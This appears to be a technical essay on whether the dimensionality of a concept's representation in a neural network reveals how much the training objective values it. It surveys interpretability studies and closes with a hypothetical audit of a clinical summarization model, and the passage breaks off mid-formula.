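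In vision models the effect of difficulty can reverse. The researchers trained two kinds of image classifier to report the colour, texture and shape of an object, with ten possible answers for each. In plain convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance and was also the easiest to learn. In ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, shape explained the most variance, even though these networks also learned colour first and shape last. When the images contained two more objects, which the network could ignore, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in the ResNets.

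Dropout can also reverse the effect. With moderate dropout, the simple networks slightly favoured the hard feature when trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, but still favoured the easy one when trained with plain gradient descent. The transformers showed no such reversal. Deeper networks and smaller starting weights widened the gap, while layer width had little effect. Adding hard features to the mix of tasks tended to raise the variance of the easy ones.

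An auditor therefore can't correct for difficulty by applying a standard discount. The correction would depend on the architecture, the layer, the training algorithm and the other concepts in the data, and in some cases it would be an increase.

### Frequency is part of value

Frequency is one of the factors that make up a concept's value, which complicates one of the results from 2024. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind was present in half the examples and the other in a tenth. The rarer features explained less variance, although the networks learned all four perfectly. The researchers treat this as another bias unrelated to what the network computes. But the objective also valued the rare features less. A network that always predicts a feature's base rate has an average loss of 0.33 on that output when the feature is present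 a tenth of the time, compared with 0.69 when it is present half the time.

Part of the fall in variance also follows from arithmetic. If a feature is present in a fraction $p$ of the examples, and the average activations with and without it are a distance $D$ apart, it contributes $p(1-p)D^2$ to the variance. At the same distance, a feature present in a tenth of the examples contributes 36% as much as one present in half. The experiment does not separate these two effects from a bias towards common features.

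The number of possible answers raises a similar problem. In transformers trained on English sentences, the identity of a noun explained more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural. Noun identity also has many more possible answers. Losing a label with ten equally common answers raises the loss by 2.30 nats, more than three times as much as losing a balanced yes/no label, so the extra variance could partly reflect noun identity's greater value to the training objective.

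### One allotment, several objectives

Neuroscientists have a more developed theory of how frequency and the objective combine. Under the efficient coding hypothesis, sensory systems make the best use of limited resources. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* describes its central prediction, that neurons should devote more of their range to stimuli that are frequent or matter for behaviour. Someone who saw only the neurons could not tell whether frequency or behavioural importance had produced the allocation.

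Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, worked this out for a single stimulus variable $s$, such as the orientation of an edge. The brain has $N$ neurons and an average budget of $R$ spikes per second. Let $p(s)$ be the frequency of each orientation, $d(s)$ the density of neurons tuned to it, and $g(s)$ their maximum firing rate, or gain. The precision of the code at $s$ is roughly proportional to $d^2g$. The best code solves

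$$\max \int p\, f(d^2 g)\, ds \quad \text{subject to} \quad \int d\, ds = N, \quad \int p\, g\, ds = R.$$

The function $f$ expresses the objective, and it is the logarithm if the objective is to transmit as much information as possible. The benefit of adding a neuron at $s$ is then proportional to $p/d$. This benefit is the same everywhere when neurons are allocated optimally, so the density $d$ is proportional to the frequency $p$.

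If the aim is to minimize the squared error in telling similar stimuli apart, $f(x) = -1/x$. Balancing the benefits of extra spikes makes gain proportional to $1/d$. Balancing the benefits of extra neurons then makes $p/d^2$ constant, so density is proportional to the square root of frequency. For objectives of the form $x^\alpha$, the exponent is $(1-\alpha)/(1-3\alpha)$. Suppose a researcher finds twice as many neurons tuned to horizontal edges as to diagonal ones:

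| Objective | Density of neurons | How much more common horizontal edges must be |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit the most information | Proportional to $p$ | 2 times |
| Minimize squared discrimination error | Proportional to $\sqrt{p}$ | 4 times |
| Maximize the average fifth root of precision | Proportional to $p^2$ | 1.4 times |

Measuring gain as well would help distinguish the two objectives if each gives every stimulus the same weight, because gain is constant under the information objective and lower for common stimuli under the discrimination objective. But if a weight $w(s)$ multiplies the information term, the same method of solution gives a density proportional to $wp$ and a gain proportional to $w$. With $w = 1/\sqrt{p}$, both match those of the unweighted discrimination objective. Even someone who knew the stimulus frequencies could not then use density and gain to tell that objective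 from an information objective that gives rare stimuli more weight.

With independent data on frequency, researchers can at least test one proposed objective against another. In *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016) compared each objective's predictions with recordings from cats and monkeys and with human perceptual thresholds. They covered five attributes, including the pitch of sounds and the orientation of edges. The information objective predicted the data well, and the discrimination objective did much worse. For the speed of moving images, natural frequencies were hard to measure, so they used the theory to infer the frequencies from human thresholds. They could make this inference, which is close to what an auditor would do, because they had already assumed an objective.

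The objective that best fits one part of a system may not fit the rest. *Transformations of sensory information in the brain suggest changing criteria for optimality* applies the theory to binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images, and argues that the best-fitting objective changes as the signal passes through the brain.

The theory also describes how to divide neurons among the values of a single variable, and Ganguli and Simoncelli note that extending it to several variables is not straightforward. It does not predict how many dimensions each of two concepts would get.

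### Common features without scarce resources

According to efficient coding theory, neural systems encode common stimuli more precisely because their resources are limited. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, found that artificial networks favour common features even when they have ample capacity to represent every feature. They measured a layer's sensitivity to a property as the squared change in its activations when the property changes slightly. Networks trained to classify photographs were most sensitive to changes in orientation near horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in photographs.

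The researchers retrained the network on altered photographs to separate the effects of the data from those of the architecture. When they shifted every hue by 90 degrees, the network's peaks of sensitivity to hue shifted too. When they rotated the photographs by 45 degrees, its sensitivity to orientation shifted only partly, leaving some preference for horizontal and vertical. They traced part of that preference to how some networks pool information over a rectangular grid of pixels.

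They attribute the effect of the data to the speed of learning. A simplified version shows how frequency can matter even when value is equal. Suppose that a single layer of weights predicts a number by adding up contributions from unrelated features. Each feature is absent in most examples and otherwise equals +1 or −1 equally often. If a feature is present in a share $p$ of examples and its correct weight is $b$, then gradient descent on half the squared error, starting from zero, gives the weight

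$$u(t) = b\,(1 - e^{-pt})$$

after training time $t$. The value of the feature is $\tfrac12 p b^2$. Take two features of equal value:

| Share of examples | Correct weight | Value | Learned at $t=5$ | Learned at $t=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 39% | 95% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.2 | 86% | Nearly 100% |

A network learns a common feature faster than a rare one because more examples adjust the common feature's weight. The rare feature catches up with enough training, but real training often stops before the network has fully learned its rarer features.

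Benjamin and colleagues tested the same idea in a nonlinear network that classified the orientation of striped images. The most common orientation appeared three times as often as the rarest. They then deleted labels at random, more often for common orientations, until frequency times information per example was equal for every orientation. That product corresponds to frequency times extra loss in the formula for value. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations. It did not learn a frequent feature that carried no information about the labels, so frequency gave that feature no such advantage.

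This is the clearest evidence that frequency can make a concept more prominent than its contribution to value would explain. But the measure was sensitivity, and a network can become more sensitive to a signal along a single direction without devoting more dimensions to it.

### Frequency and complexity in larger models

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give a model in which frequency does increase the number of dimensions. A layer with $N$ dimensions has to serve several tasks, and each task draws on its own set of perpendicular directions. If task $k$ appears with frequency $\pi_k$, and losing its $j$th direction would cost $\lambda_{k,j}$ on that task, the direction has utility

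$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}.$$

The best network keeps the $N$ directions with the highest utility, whichever tasks they serve. As in minority collapse, one could not tell a task's frequency from its weight in the loss by looking at the geometry. A task can take up many dimensions in this account, but not in the one by Scherlis and colleagues.

Consider four tasks that share a layer with 11 dimensions. Directions with a utility of about 0.02 or more fit into the layer:

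| Task | Frequency | Cost of losing each direction | Total loss at stake | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on | 0.66 | 4 |
| B | 0.1 | 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on | 0.16 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.33 for each of five | 0.16 | 5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.16 for each of ten | 0.16 | 0 |

Tasks A and B support the third premise, because they have the same structure and the more valuable one gets more dimensions. But B, C and D have the same frequency and total value, and they get two, five and no dimensions respectively. Task C has a quarter of A's value but gets more dimensions. The number of dimensions depends on how a task's value is divided among its directions, so an auditor could not predict it from the total alone.

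Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks at chosen frequencies. One task was to add numbers, represented by arbitrary tokens, and give the remainder after division. Models represent such numbers with wave-like patterns called Fourier modes, which were more fully present when the task was more common or the model was larger. Another task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order. The models represented that order along a single direction, so greater frequency could make the representation clearer without adding a dimension.

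They also kept a task's overall frequency the same but left longer gaps between the batches that contained it, and the models ended with a higher loss on that task. Their small simulated networks lost what they had learned about a rare task before it appeared again, because updates from common tasks overwrote it. So the training schedule can affect how well a network represents a concept even if the concept's frequency and weight stay fixed.

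The geometry of a model's representations can indicate how often terms appeared together in its training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied facts such as which instrument a musician plays. For each type of fact, they tested whether one linear map could turn the model's representation of the subject into its representation of the answer. The quality of the map correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training text. In a model with 7 billion weights, good linear maps consistently formed once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether this happened early or late in training.

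They then used the quality of these maps to predict how often an answer appeared in the training text. About 70% of predictions were within a factor of ten, while predictions from the model's accuracy and confidence were barely better than a simple baseline. The method was much worse at predicting how often a subject and its answer appeared together. These measurements concern how linear a representation is, not how many dimensions it has, but they suggest that an auditor who infers what the objective values from a network's geometry may partly be measuring how often words appear in the training text.

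A model can know a fact even when the linear map for it is weak. The 7-billion-weight model named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits based on the linear map succeeded 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) proposes a similar mix of causes for how strongly a model encodes the language of a text. The strength should depend on the language's value to the training objective, meaning how much it helps the model's predictions, but also on how easily the model can recognize the language, which is separate from value.

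Difficulty and frequency are hard to separate. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks' apparent preference for simple patterns is a preference for frequent ones, because simple patterns are also common in the data. Even the parity experiment doesn't fully rule this out. Both answers to each question were equally common, but each value of the easy input appeared in half the examples, and each combination of the four inputs behind the hard feature appeared in only a sixteenth.

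### What researchers can control for

Some of these influences are manageable, at least for someone who can retrain the network:

| Influence | Possible control | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Count the concept in the training data, or resample the data to equalize it | Many concepts have no fixed wording to count |
| Number of answers | Recode each concept as a balanced yes/no label | The recoded label may miss most of the concept |
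| Output position | Shuffle the order of outputs across training runs | Ordinary text has its own order |
| Learning order | Train on the slower concept first | Concepts in a large dataset arrive together |
| Architecture | Compare with an untrained network, or retrain on shifted data | The effect may change during training |
| Difficulty | Count every relevant input pattern | The researcher must know which inputs matter |

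In the parity experiment, a linear probe could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy before any training. Some of a concept's apparent size may therefore come from the inputs and the architecture. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one takes little compute and can help detect this.

The effect of difficulty is the hardest to remove. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann closed the gap only by both changing the order of training and counting all 16 input patterns, and they expect both steps to be difficult or impossible for a large language model. A parity of 20 inputs has over a million patterns, and nobody has a list of the inputs that determine whether a sentence is sarcastic.

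A safer design is to train several copies of a network that differ only in how heavily the loss weights one concept, and measure how that concept's dimensionality changes. Its difficulty, frequency and number of labels would be the same in every copy. The result would show how the weight affects the concept's dimensionality in that architecture, but it would not justify ranking the concept against another.

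## How large concepts have measured in trained models

Most published measurements of concepts come from single trained networks rather than matched copies trained with different loss weights, so they can't show how a concept's size changes with its value to the training objective. They do allow a rougher check. If size follows value, the concepts that probably matter most to a network's training objective should also be the largest.

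### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues test a proposed concept subspace with four measures, each the score of a newly trained linear probe. For a gender subspace, with profession as the second concept, they are:

- **Retention:** accuracy for gender inside the subspace, which should be high.
- **Leakage:** accuracy for gender in what remains after deleting the subspace, which should be low.
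- **Purity:** error rate for profession inside the subspace, which should be high.
- **Interference:** error rate for profession after deleting the subspace, which should be low.

They compared five ways of finding the subspace. Its size again follows the number of labels: one dimension for gender and about 27 for profession. The researchers found each subspace on one part of a set of short biographies, trained the probes on a second part and tested them on a third:

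| Method | What it computes | Gender: retention / leakage | Profession: retention / leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weights of a linear classifier | 99.3% / 98.7% | 77.7% / 63.8% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Directions that best separate labels relative to the spread within each label | 99.3% / 99.0% | 76.0% / 63.0% |
| Centroid PCA | Span of the labels' mean activations | 99.2% / 58.2% | 72.2% / 29.8% |
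| Covariance | Covariance between activations and labels | 99.1% / 58.6% | 72.0% / 30.0% |
| LEACE | The same covariance after whitening | 99.3% / 58.6% | 76.0% / 30.0% |
| Random baseline | Random directions | 60.3% / 99.1% | 53.4% / 74.3% |

A probe on the full activations scored 99.1% for gender and 74.7% for profession, compared with 53.5% and 30.0% for always guessing the most common label.

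All five methods found a subspace from which a probe could read gender as well as from the whole layer. Deleting the logistic-regression subspace left gender almost as readable as before, while deleting the LEACE subspace made it nearly unreadable, so the two subspaces must differ and BERT must store information about gender redundantly. Even if a probe can read gender as well from one dimension as from the whole layer, gender may take up more than one dimension, because the same information may also be elsewhere. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem in recent language models, where a probe could still identify the language of a text after the researchers deleted the estimated language subspace.

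Subspaces for different concepts can also overlap. A probe could read gender with 99.2% accuracy from within the profession subspace that centroid PCA found. Deleting LEACE's profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. An auditor who attributed all 27 dimensions to profession would also be counting some of the space that encodes gender.

Naowarat and colleagues also repeated the measurements after training BERT further to predict profession, which comes close to changing how much the objective values a concept. Before this training, a probe restricted to random directions identified profession 53.4% of the time. Afterwards it scored 84.1%, the same as a probe on the full activations. For gender, the random-direction probe's score fell from 60.3% to 55.3%, close to chance, although a probe on the full activations still scored 96.1%.

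Making profession more valuable therefore seems to have made it more prominent, which fits the inference if "size" means signal strength. The profession subspace stayed the same size, with 28 labels throughout. Leakage from LEACE's profession subspace rose from 30% to 38%, which might mean the information had spread to more directions. But gender's leakage rose more, from 58.6% to 68.5%, although the new objective did not directly reward gender.

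### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

HuBERT is a network that learns from unlabelled recordings of speech. Naowarat and colleagues looked in its eleventh layer for the subspaces that encode two concepts: which of 39 phones (speech sounds) someone is making, and who is speaking. They found these subspaces using recordings of 40 people and tested them on 40 others.

LEACE's phone subspace had 82.6% retention, close to the 87.8% that a probe reached on the full activations. Its leakage was 29.6%, well above the 7.8% from guessing, so the subspace was good but incomplete. The speaker subspace was much worse, with 48.9% retention, compared with 79.9% for the full activations, and 54.4% leakage. None of the five methods found a speaker subspace that worked well for new speakers.

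The new people were the source of the difficulty. When the researchers found the speaker subspace from recordings of the test speakers themselves, 40 dimensions held nearly all the information about who was speaking, and leakage fell to chance. They then tried to find a subspace that would work for anyone, using recordings of 1,172 other people:

| Dimensions in the speaker subspace | Speaker accuracy inside | Speaker accuracy outside | Phone accuracy inside |
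|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 11.0% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 16.1% |
| 200 | 73.8% | 15.4% | 26.5% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 69.8% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 86.1% |

The layer has 768 dimensions, and a subspace that captures nearly everything about unfamiliar voices takes up almost all of them. A subspace that large also contains nearly everything about phones. Deleting a voice subspace of up to 500 dimensions, however, does surprisingly little harm to phone recognition. With 500 dimensions deleted, the phone error rate was 17.1%, compared with 12.2% for the full activations.

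Whether this counts against the inference depends on what HuBERT's objective rewards. HuBERT is trained to predict a discrete unit for each hidden moment in a partly hidden recording. The units come from clustering short slices of sound, so they probably follow phones more closely than voices. Information about the speaker may still help, because people pronounce the same phone slightly differently. Phones are probably more valuable for the objective, yet they need fewer than 40 dimensions, while speaker identity needs hundreds.

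That is evidence against the simple version of the inference, but not a clean counterexample, because the study did not measure how much either concept lowers HuBERT's loss. The concepts also differ in structure. There are 39 phones but no limit on the number of possible voices, and new voices can differ in ways that a sample of 40 people doesn't reveal. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with faces and the world's languages. For a fixed list of 40 speakers, the two concepts need about the same number of dimensions.

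Measuring strength instead of counting dimensions reverses the ranking of phones and speakers. From a random subspace of about 40 dimensions, a probe identified phones 57.9% of the time and speakers 7.5% of the time, compared with guessing rates of 7.8% and 2.7%. Phones were therefore much more prominent in the layer. An auditor using this measure would correctly conclude that phones probably matter more to the objective, while one who counted the dimensions needed for unfamiliar speakers would conclude the opposite.

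### Sentiment along one direction

Sentiment, or how positive or negative a text is, has a large effect on a language model's outputs but appears to fit on one or two directions. This would be unexpected if a concept's size closely followed its value. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found a single direction that mostly captures sentiment across several language models. Deleting this direction removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy with which a model classified film reviews without being given examples. Deleting it only at commas accounted for nearly half of this loss, because the model collects the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation that follows it.

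Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) pushed activations along several directions and measured how much this shifted the models' preference between positive and negative answers. A single direction fitted to sentiment labels consistently shifted it most. By contrast, deleting seven random directions lowered accuracy on a set of social media posts by less than one percentage point.

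Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found a sentiment direction without using any positive or negative labels. He collected about 50 short passages for each of nine categories, such as joy, anger and neutral, and averaged a model's activations within each category. The direction along which the nine averages varied most turned out to track sentiment. He then deleted it at every layer and every position in the text:

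| Model | Sentiment accuracy before | After deleting one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% |

Deleting a random direction lowered the score by at most 0.88 points on average. These figures come from a separate classifier that predicted sentiment from the activations, so they measure what the activations contain, not how the models themselves answer. In Qwen3-8B, one direction held almost all the information the classifier used. In Llama, most of the information survived the deletion, much as gender information survived in BERT after the deletion of a probe's direction. Repeated deletion might therefore give a high count for sentiment in Llama, as it gave a count of 40 to 50 for motion direction in video models.

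Radwan's method performed at or near chance in seven tests on categorical concepts, such as classes of objects. One direction may be enough to represent sentiment because sentiment varies along a single scale, regardless of its value to the training objective.

Sentiment's value to the training objective is harder to establish than these effects suggest. A model needs sentiment to classify reviews, but it was trained to predict ordinary text, in which many words have little to do with anyone's opinion. None of the three studies reports how much the training loss would rise without sentiment. They show that a concept can control an output through one direction, but not that a concept of high value to the objective occupies only one.

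### Truth along one or two directions

The value of representing truth is easy to calculate in a small artificial example. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies a one-layer network that reads a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In some sequences both attributes are correct, and in the others both are random. If the first attribute is correct, the second is likely to be correct too, so recognizing a true statement helps the network predict the second attribute. The trained network separated true from false sequences along a direction and used it to adjust its confidence in the second attribute.

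Suppose half of the sequences are true and there are 100 possible attributes. A network that knew the correct attribute for every subject but ignored whether the first statement was true would have an average loss of 2.97 on the second attribute. Using the first statement's truth lowers the loss to 2.33, a difference of 0.64, which is almost as much as the network in the parity experiment would lose on one of its outputs. A single direction is enough to represent whether the first statement was true.

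In a full language model the picture is less tidy. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and took the main direction along which the activations in each pair differed. He compared this direction with a linear probe that could use the whole activation. The scores are AUC values, so 0.5 is guessing:

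| Statements | One direction | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of familiar facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from two different collections | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when the model knows fewer of the facts. If so, a concept could grow as the model's grasp of it got worse, which could mislead an auditor who treated size as a measure of value. But the gap grew by only 0.011 between familiar and obscure facts, and the familiar set contained just 45 pairs. The much larger gap for the mixed collection is better evidence for his other explanation, that different kinds of fact use somewhat different directions.

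Representing truth takes one direction when the test sentences are all affirmative and two when some include the word "not". A direction fitted to affirmative statements ranked a true affirmative statement above a false one 98% of the time, but did so only 8% of the time for negated statements, nearly reversing their order. A direction that combined the two kinds of statement scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

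Even punctuation affected the result. Vicidomini recorded the activation at the full stop that ended each sentence. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, and the average gap across six models between one direction and the full probe fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked almost perfectly one-dimensional, because the difference between the activations partly reflected which word came last. All these scores measure what a probe can read, not how much Qwen's predictions depend on truth.

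### Tasks learned from examples

A language model can often work out a task from examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. A prompt might list 12 countries with their capitals and then name a thirteenth country. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for the part of Llama-3-8B's activations that holds the inferred task. They studied 34 relations, such as country to capital, at a layer near the end of the network.

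One study computed the covariance between a layer's activations and the vectors the model uses to output the correct answers, then kept the fewest directions that accounted for 98% of the squared covariance. In the main experiment, this gave 73 directions in a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

One test of whether the model uses this subspace ran each question twice, once with good examples and once with scrambled ones. The model answered 66.0% correctly with good examples and 40.0% with scrambled ones. Copying only the 73-dimensional part of the activation from the good run into the scrambled run raised accuracy to 60.5%, restoring 78.8% of the difference. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions restored none of it. In another test, intervening on the subspace redirected the model from one relation to another 58.8% of the time. Intervening on a random subspace of the same size did so 2.3% of the time,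 no more often than without any intervention.

This is strong evidence that a small part of the layer controls the behaviour, but weaker evidence about how large that part is. The estimated rank fell from 69 to 61 with more data, probably because small samples include some directions that are noise. It also varied between 68 and 74 depending on the number of examples in the prompt. Tang and colleagues caution that the data do not yield a single "true" rank and that the number depends on the method and the 98% threshold. The remaining dimensions also have some use. When the researchers added them to a run without examples, accuracy rose from 39% to 58% as the number of examples they were derived from increased from one to 12.

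The range of 61 to 74 dimensions is also for 34 relations combined. If the activations depended only on the prompt's relation, their covariance could have at most 34 directions. The others must reflect differences between questions about the same relation, such as their answers. A test with more relations or more varied answers could well have given a higher number with the same model and training objective. The experiment therefore shows that in-context learning matters in these prompts, but it doesn't link the number of dimensions to the value of in-context learning in training.

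### Size and the complexity of the content

Two studies of whole sentences suggest that size increases with how much the content can vary. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, generated sentences from a template with 12 slots and 50 possible words for each. In one dataset they chose all 12 words independently. In others they tied neighbouring words in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three independent choices. Each word was equally common in every dataset.

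Among the four datasets, those with more independent choices produced activations with higher intrinsic dimension, as estimated with TwoNN. This order held in every layer of the fully trained models. The same network processed all four datasets, so neither its training objective nor its training data can explain the differences. More varied content may also give a model more to predict, so complexity and value can rise together, but this experiment changed only the inputs.

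The linear dimension, counted as the number of principal components that account for 99% of the variance, was on the order of a thousand, while the intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence, which destroyed the meaning, the intrinsic dimension fell sharply and the linear dimension rose. In seven of nine models, the linear dimension closely tracked the dataset's size after compression by a standard program. Lee and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension reflects meaningful structure and linear dimension reflects surface variety.

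The linear dimension also grew in proportion to layer width, even though the Pythia models were trained on the same kind of text with the same objective. The intrinsic dimension hardly changed with width. An auditor who compared the linear dimensions of a small model and a large one might mistake the effect of width for a difference in what training rewards.

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared closely matched English sentences in six language models. One comparison changed only the word joining two clauses. In "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting", the clauses are side by side. Replacing "and" with "that" nests the second clause inside the first. From the middle layers onwards, or earlier in one model, representations of the nested sentences had a higher estimated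 intrinsic dimension.

The other comparisons gave less consistent results. Sentences with a clause in the middle, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", are harder for people to process than sentences like "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The harder sentences had a higher dimension in the earlier layers, but the order reversed in later layers in four of the six models. Ambiguous sentences usually had a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones. Longer inputs also tended to have higher estimates, so the absolute numbers are weak evidence about grammar.

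These differences probably don't come from frequency, since the harder constructions are unlikely to be more common in ordinary text. They could still be related to value. Removing a layer tended to change the predicted next word more often for nested sentences than for joined ones, so nested sentences may depend more on what the layers compute. But the other two comparisons showed no such difference, even though the dimensions differed there too. Baroni and colleagues say that the relation between intrinsic dimension and complexity still needs a mechanistic explanation.

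Both studies use nearest-neighbour estimates, which can be biased and do not isolate a concept such as nesting. The studies' most useful result for an auditor is that changing the inputs can change the measured size even when the objective stays fixed.

### Many tasks from one objective

DINOv2 is a vision network that learned from images without labels. Its objective rewards consistent assignments of images and image patches to a large set of learned prototypes, and a further term rewards spreading the activations out. No part of it requires the network to estimate an object's distance or find its outline. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigated which of the network's concepts are useful for such tasks.

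Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to describe the activation for each image patch as a combination of at most about eight directions from a dictionary of 32,000. These combinations reproduced more than 88% of the variance. The researchers then calculated how much each direction contributed to linear readouts for three tasks.

The tasks drew on different parts of the dictionary, often with little overlap. Segmentation, which divides an image into labelled regions, relied on entries that respond to the edges of objects. Depth estimation relied on perspective, shadows and changes in texture. Classification used a much wider range, including entries that respond everywhere except on an object, but only when the image contains that object.

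Classification uses the most of these entries, followed by segmentation and then depth, but that doesn't show that DINOv2's objective values the tasks in that order. Fel and colleagues suggest that classification uses more entries because its readout must distinguish many classes and so has a higher rank. The count therefore partly measures the task chosen after training. It also doesn't give the number of dimensions each task uses, because the 32,000 entries are directions in a space of only 768 dimensions. The 100 most important entries for each task were more alike than random entries and concentrated in fewer dimensions.

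Position in the image provides a cleaner measurement. In the early layers, a linear probe could identify a patch's exact position, and the directions it used spanned many dimensions. In the final layers they spanned about two, as expected if the network kept only a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The probe also became much less accurate after the eighth layer. The same loss trained every layer, so it does not assign position one fixed size, and an auditor's result depends on which layer they measure.

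### Sizes and likely values compared

The table below lists the measured sizes alongside rough judgements of value. These studies did not measure the rise in training loss, so the last column is inferred from the objective, except where it refers to the calculation for truth.

| Concept | Model | Measure | Size | Likely value to the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | BERT | Subspace found from two labels | 1, with redundant copies elsewhere | Moderate; it helps predict pronouns and names |
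| Profession | BERT | Subspace found from 28 labels | About 27, before and after training on profession | Higher after that training |
| Phones | HuBERT | Subspace found from 39 labels | Fewer than 40 | High; the units to be predicted follow speech sounds |
| Speaker identity | HuBERT | Dimensions needed to identify speakers | About 40 for known speakers, hundreds for new ones | Probably lower than phones |
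| Sentiment | Several language models | Effect of deleting or steering one direction | 1 main direction, sometimes with copies elsewhere | High in reviews, unknown across all text |
| Truth | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy of readouts from a few directions | 1 for familiar affirmative facts, 2 with negation | Unknown in Qwen; 0.64 per prediction in the worked example for a one-layer network |
| Task inferred from examples | Llama-3-8B | Directions holding 98% of squared covariance | 61–74 for 34 relations together | High in such prompts, unknown across all text |
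| Content of template sentences | Pythia models | TwoNN; components holding 99% of variance | On the order of 10; on the order of 1,000 | Unknown; size changed with the inputs under one objective |
| Nested clauses, compared with joined ones | Six language models | TwoNN | Higher from the middle layers onwards in most models | Unknown; nested sentences are probably rarer |
| Position in an image | DINOv2 | Dimensions spanned by a position probe | Many in early layers, about 2 in the last | Unknown, but the same loss applies to every layer |

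## Using a concept's size to audit an objective

Suppose a hospital buys the network from the earlier example, which summarizes patients' notes and has 2 dimensions for drug allergies and 30 for billing codes. The supplier lets an auditor run the model and read its activations, but keeps the training data and the loss secret. The auditor labels 3,000 notes for whether each records an allergy and which of 31 billing codes applies, then measures the size of both concepts using erasure counts at one layer. The numbers are hypothetical, but a real audit could follow the same steps.

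### Two sizes and their rival explanations

The auditor suspects that the objective undervalues allergies. Both sizes have other possible explanations:

| Explanation | Why allergies might look small | Why billing codes might look large | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | They help little with the training task | They help a lot | Delete the concept and measure the damage |
| Frequency | Few notes mention one | Every note has one | Count both in the training data |
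| Structure | The label has two answers | The label has 31 answers | Recode both as balanced yes/no labels |
| Learning time | Training stopped before the network had learned them fully | The network learned them early, and they kept growing | Measure saved copies from earlier in training |
| Estimator error | The probes were too weak to find the rest | Poorly estimated directions added extra deletions | Vary the number of notes and plant a signal of known size |
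| Coordinates | The signal happens to be separate from correlated noise | The signal is mixed with correlated noise | Change the coordinates, undo the change in the next layer and measure again |

The auditor starts with relabelling because it takes little work. The new billing label records only whether the code is for surgery. The count falls from 30 to 2, the same as for allergies, so the gap came from the number of labels. But equal counts don't show that the objective values the two concepts equally, because the count for a yes/no label can't vary much.

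To check the estimator, the auditor adds an artificial yes/no signal to the activations along one known direction and counts how many deletions it takes to remove the signal. If it also takes two, the second direction for allergies is probably an error of the method. The auditor can also repeat the allergy count with 1,000 and 2,000 notes to see whether the count is still falling as the sample grows.

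To test whether the count depends on the choice of coordinates, the auditor stretches some directions of the layer and adjusts the next layer's weights so that the summaries stay the same. If the count changes, it partly reflects that arbitrary choice. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, using programs that recognize a picture from the weights of a small network that encodes it. One program identified simple shapes with 96.7% accuracy. After the researchers reordered and rescaled the small network's neurons, which left the picture unchanged, the program's accuracy fell to 20.0%. Passing such a test doesn't make a measure good, however. A program designed to be unaffected by these changes scored only 71.7%, while one that used the encoded picture itself scored 100%.

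Testing the remaining two rival explanations requires the supplier's help. Saved copies of the network from earlier in training would show whether it was still learning about allergies when training stopped. The number of training notes that mention an allergy would show whether the concept was rare, and a supplier might release that number without releasing the notes. Since frequency is one of the factors in value, a low number could explain why the objective neglects allergies, but it wouldn't show that the objective values them.

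### Removal, gradients and behaviour

The direct test of value is to delete each concept from the activations and measure how much the loss rises, but this auditor doesn't have the loss. There is a partial solution if the supplier trained the model to predict words and its probabilities match the real frequencies. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the intact model gives to word $i$, and $q_i$ the probability it gives after the deletion. The expected rise in loss is then

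$$\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

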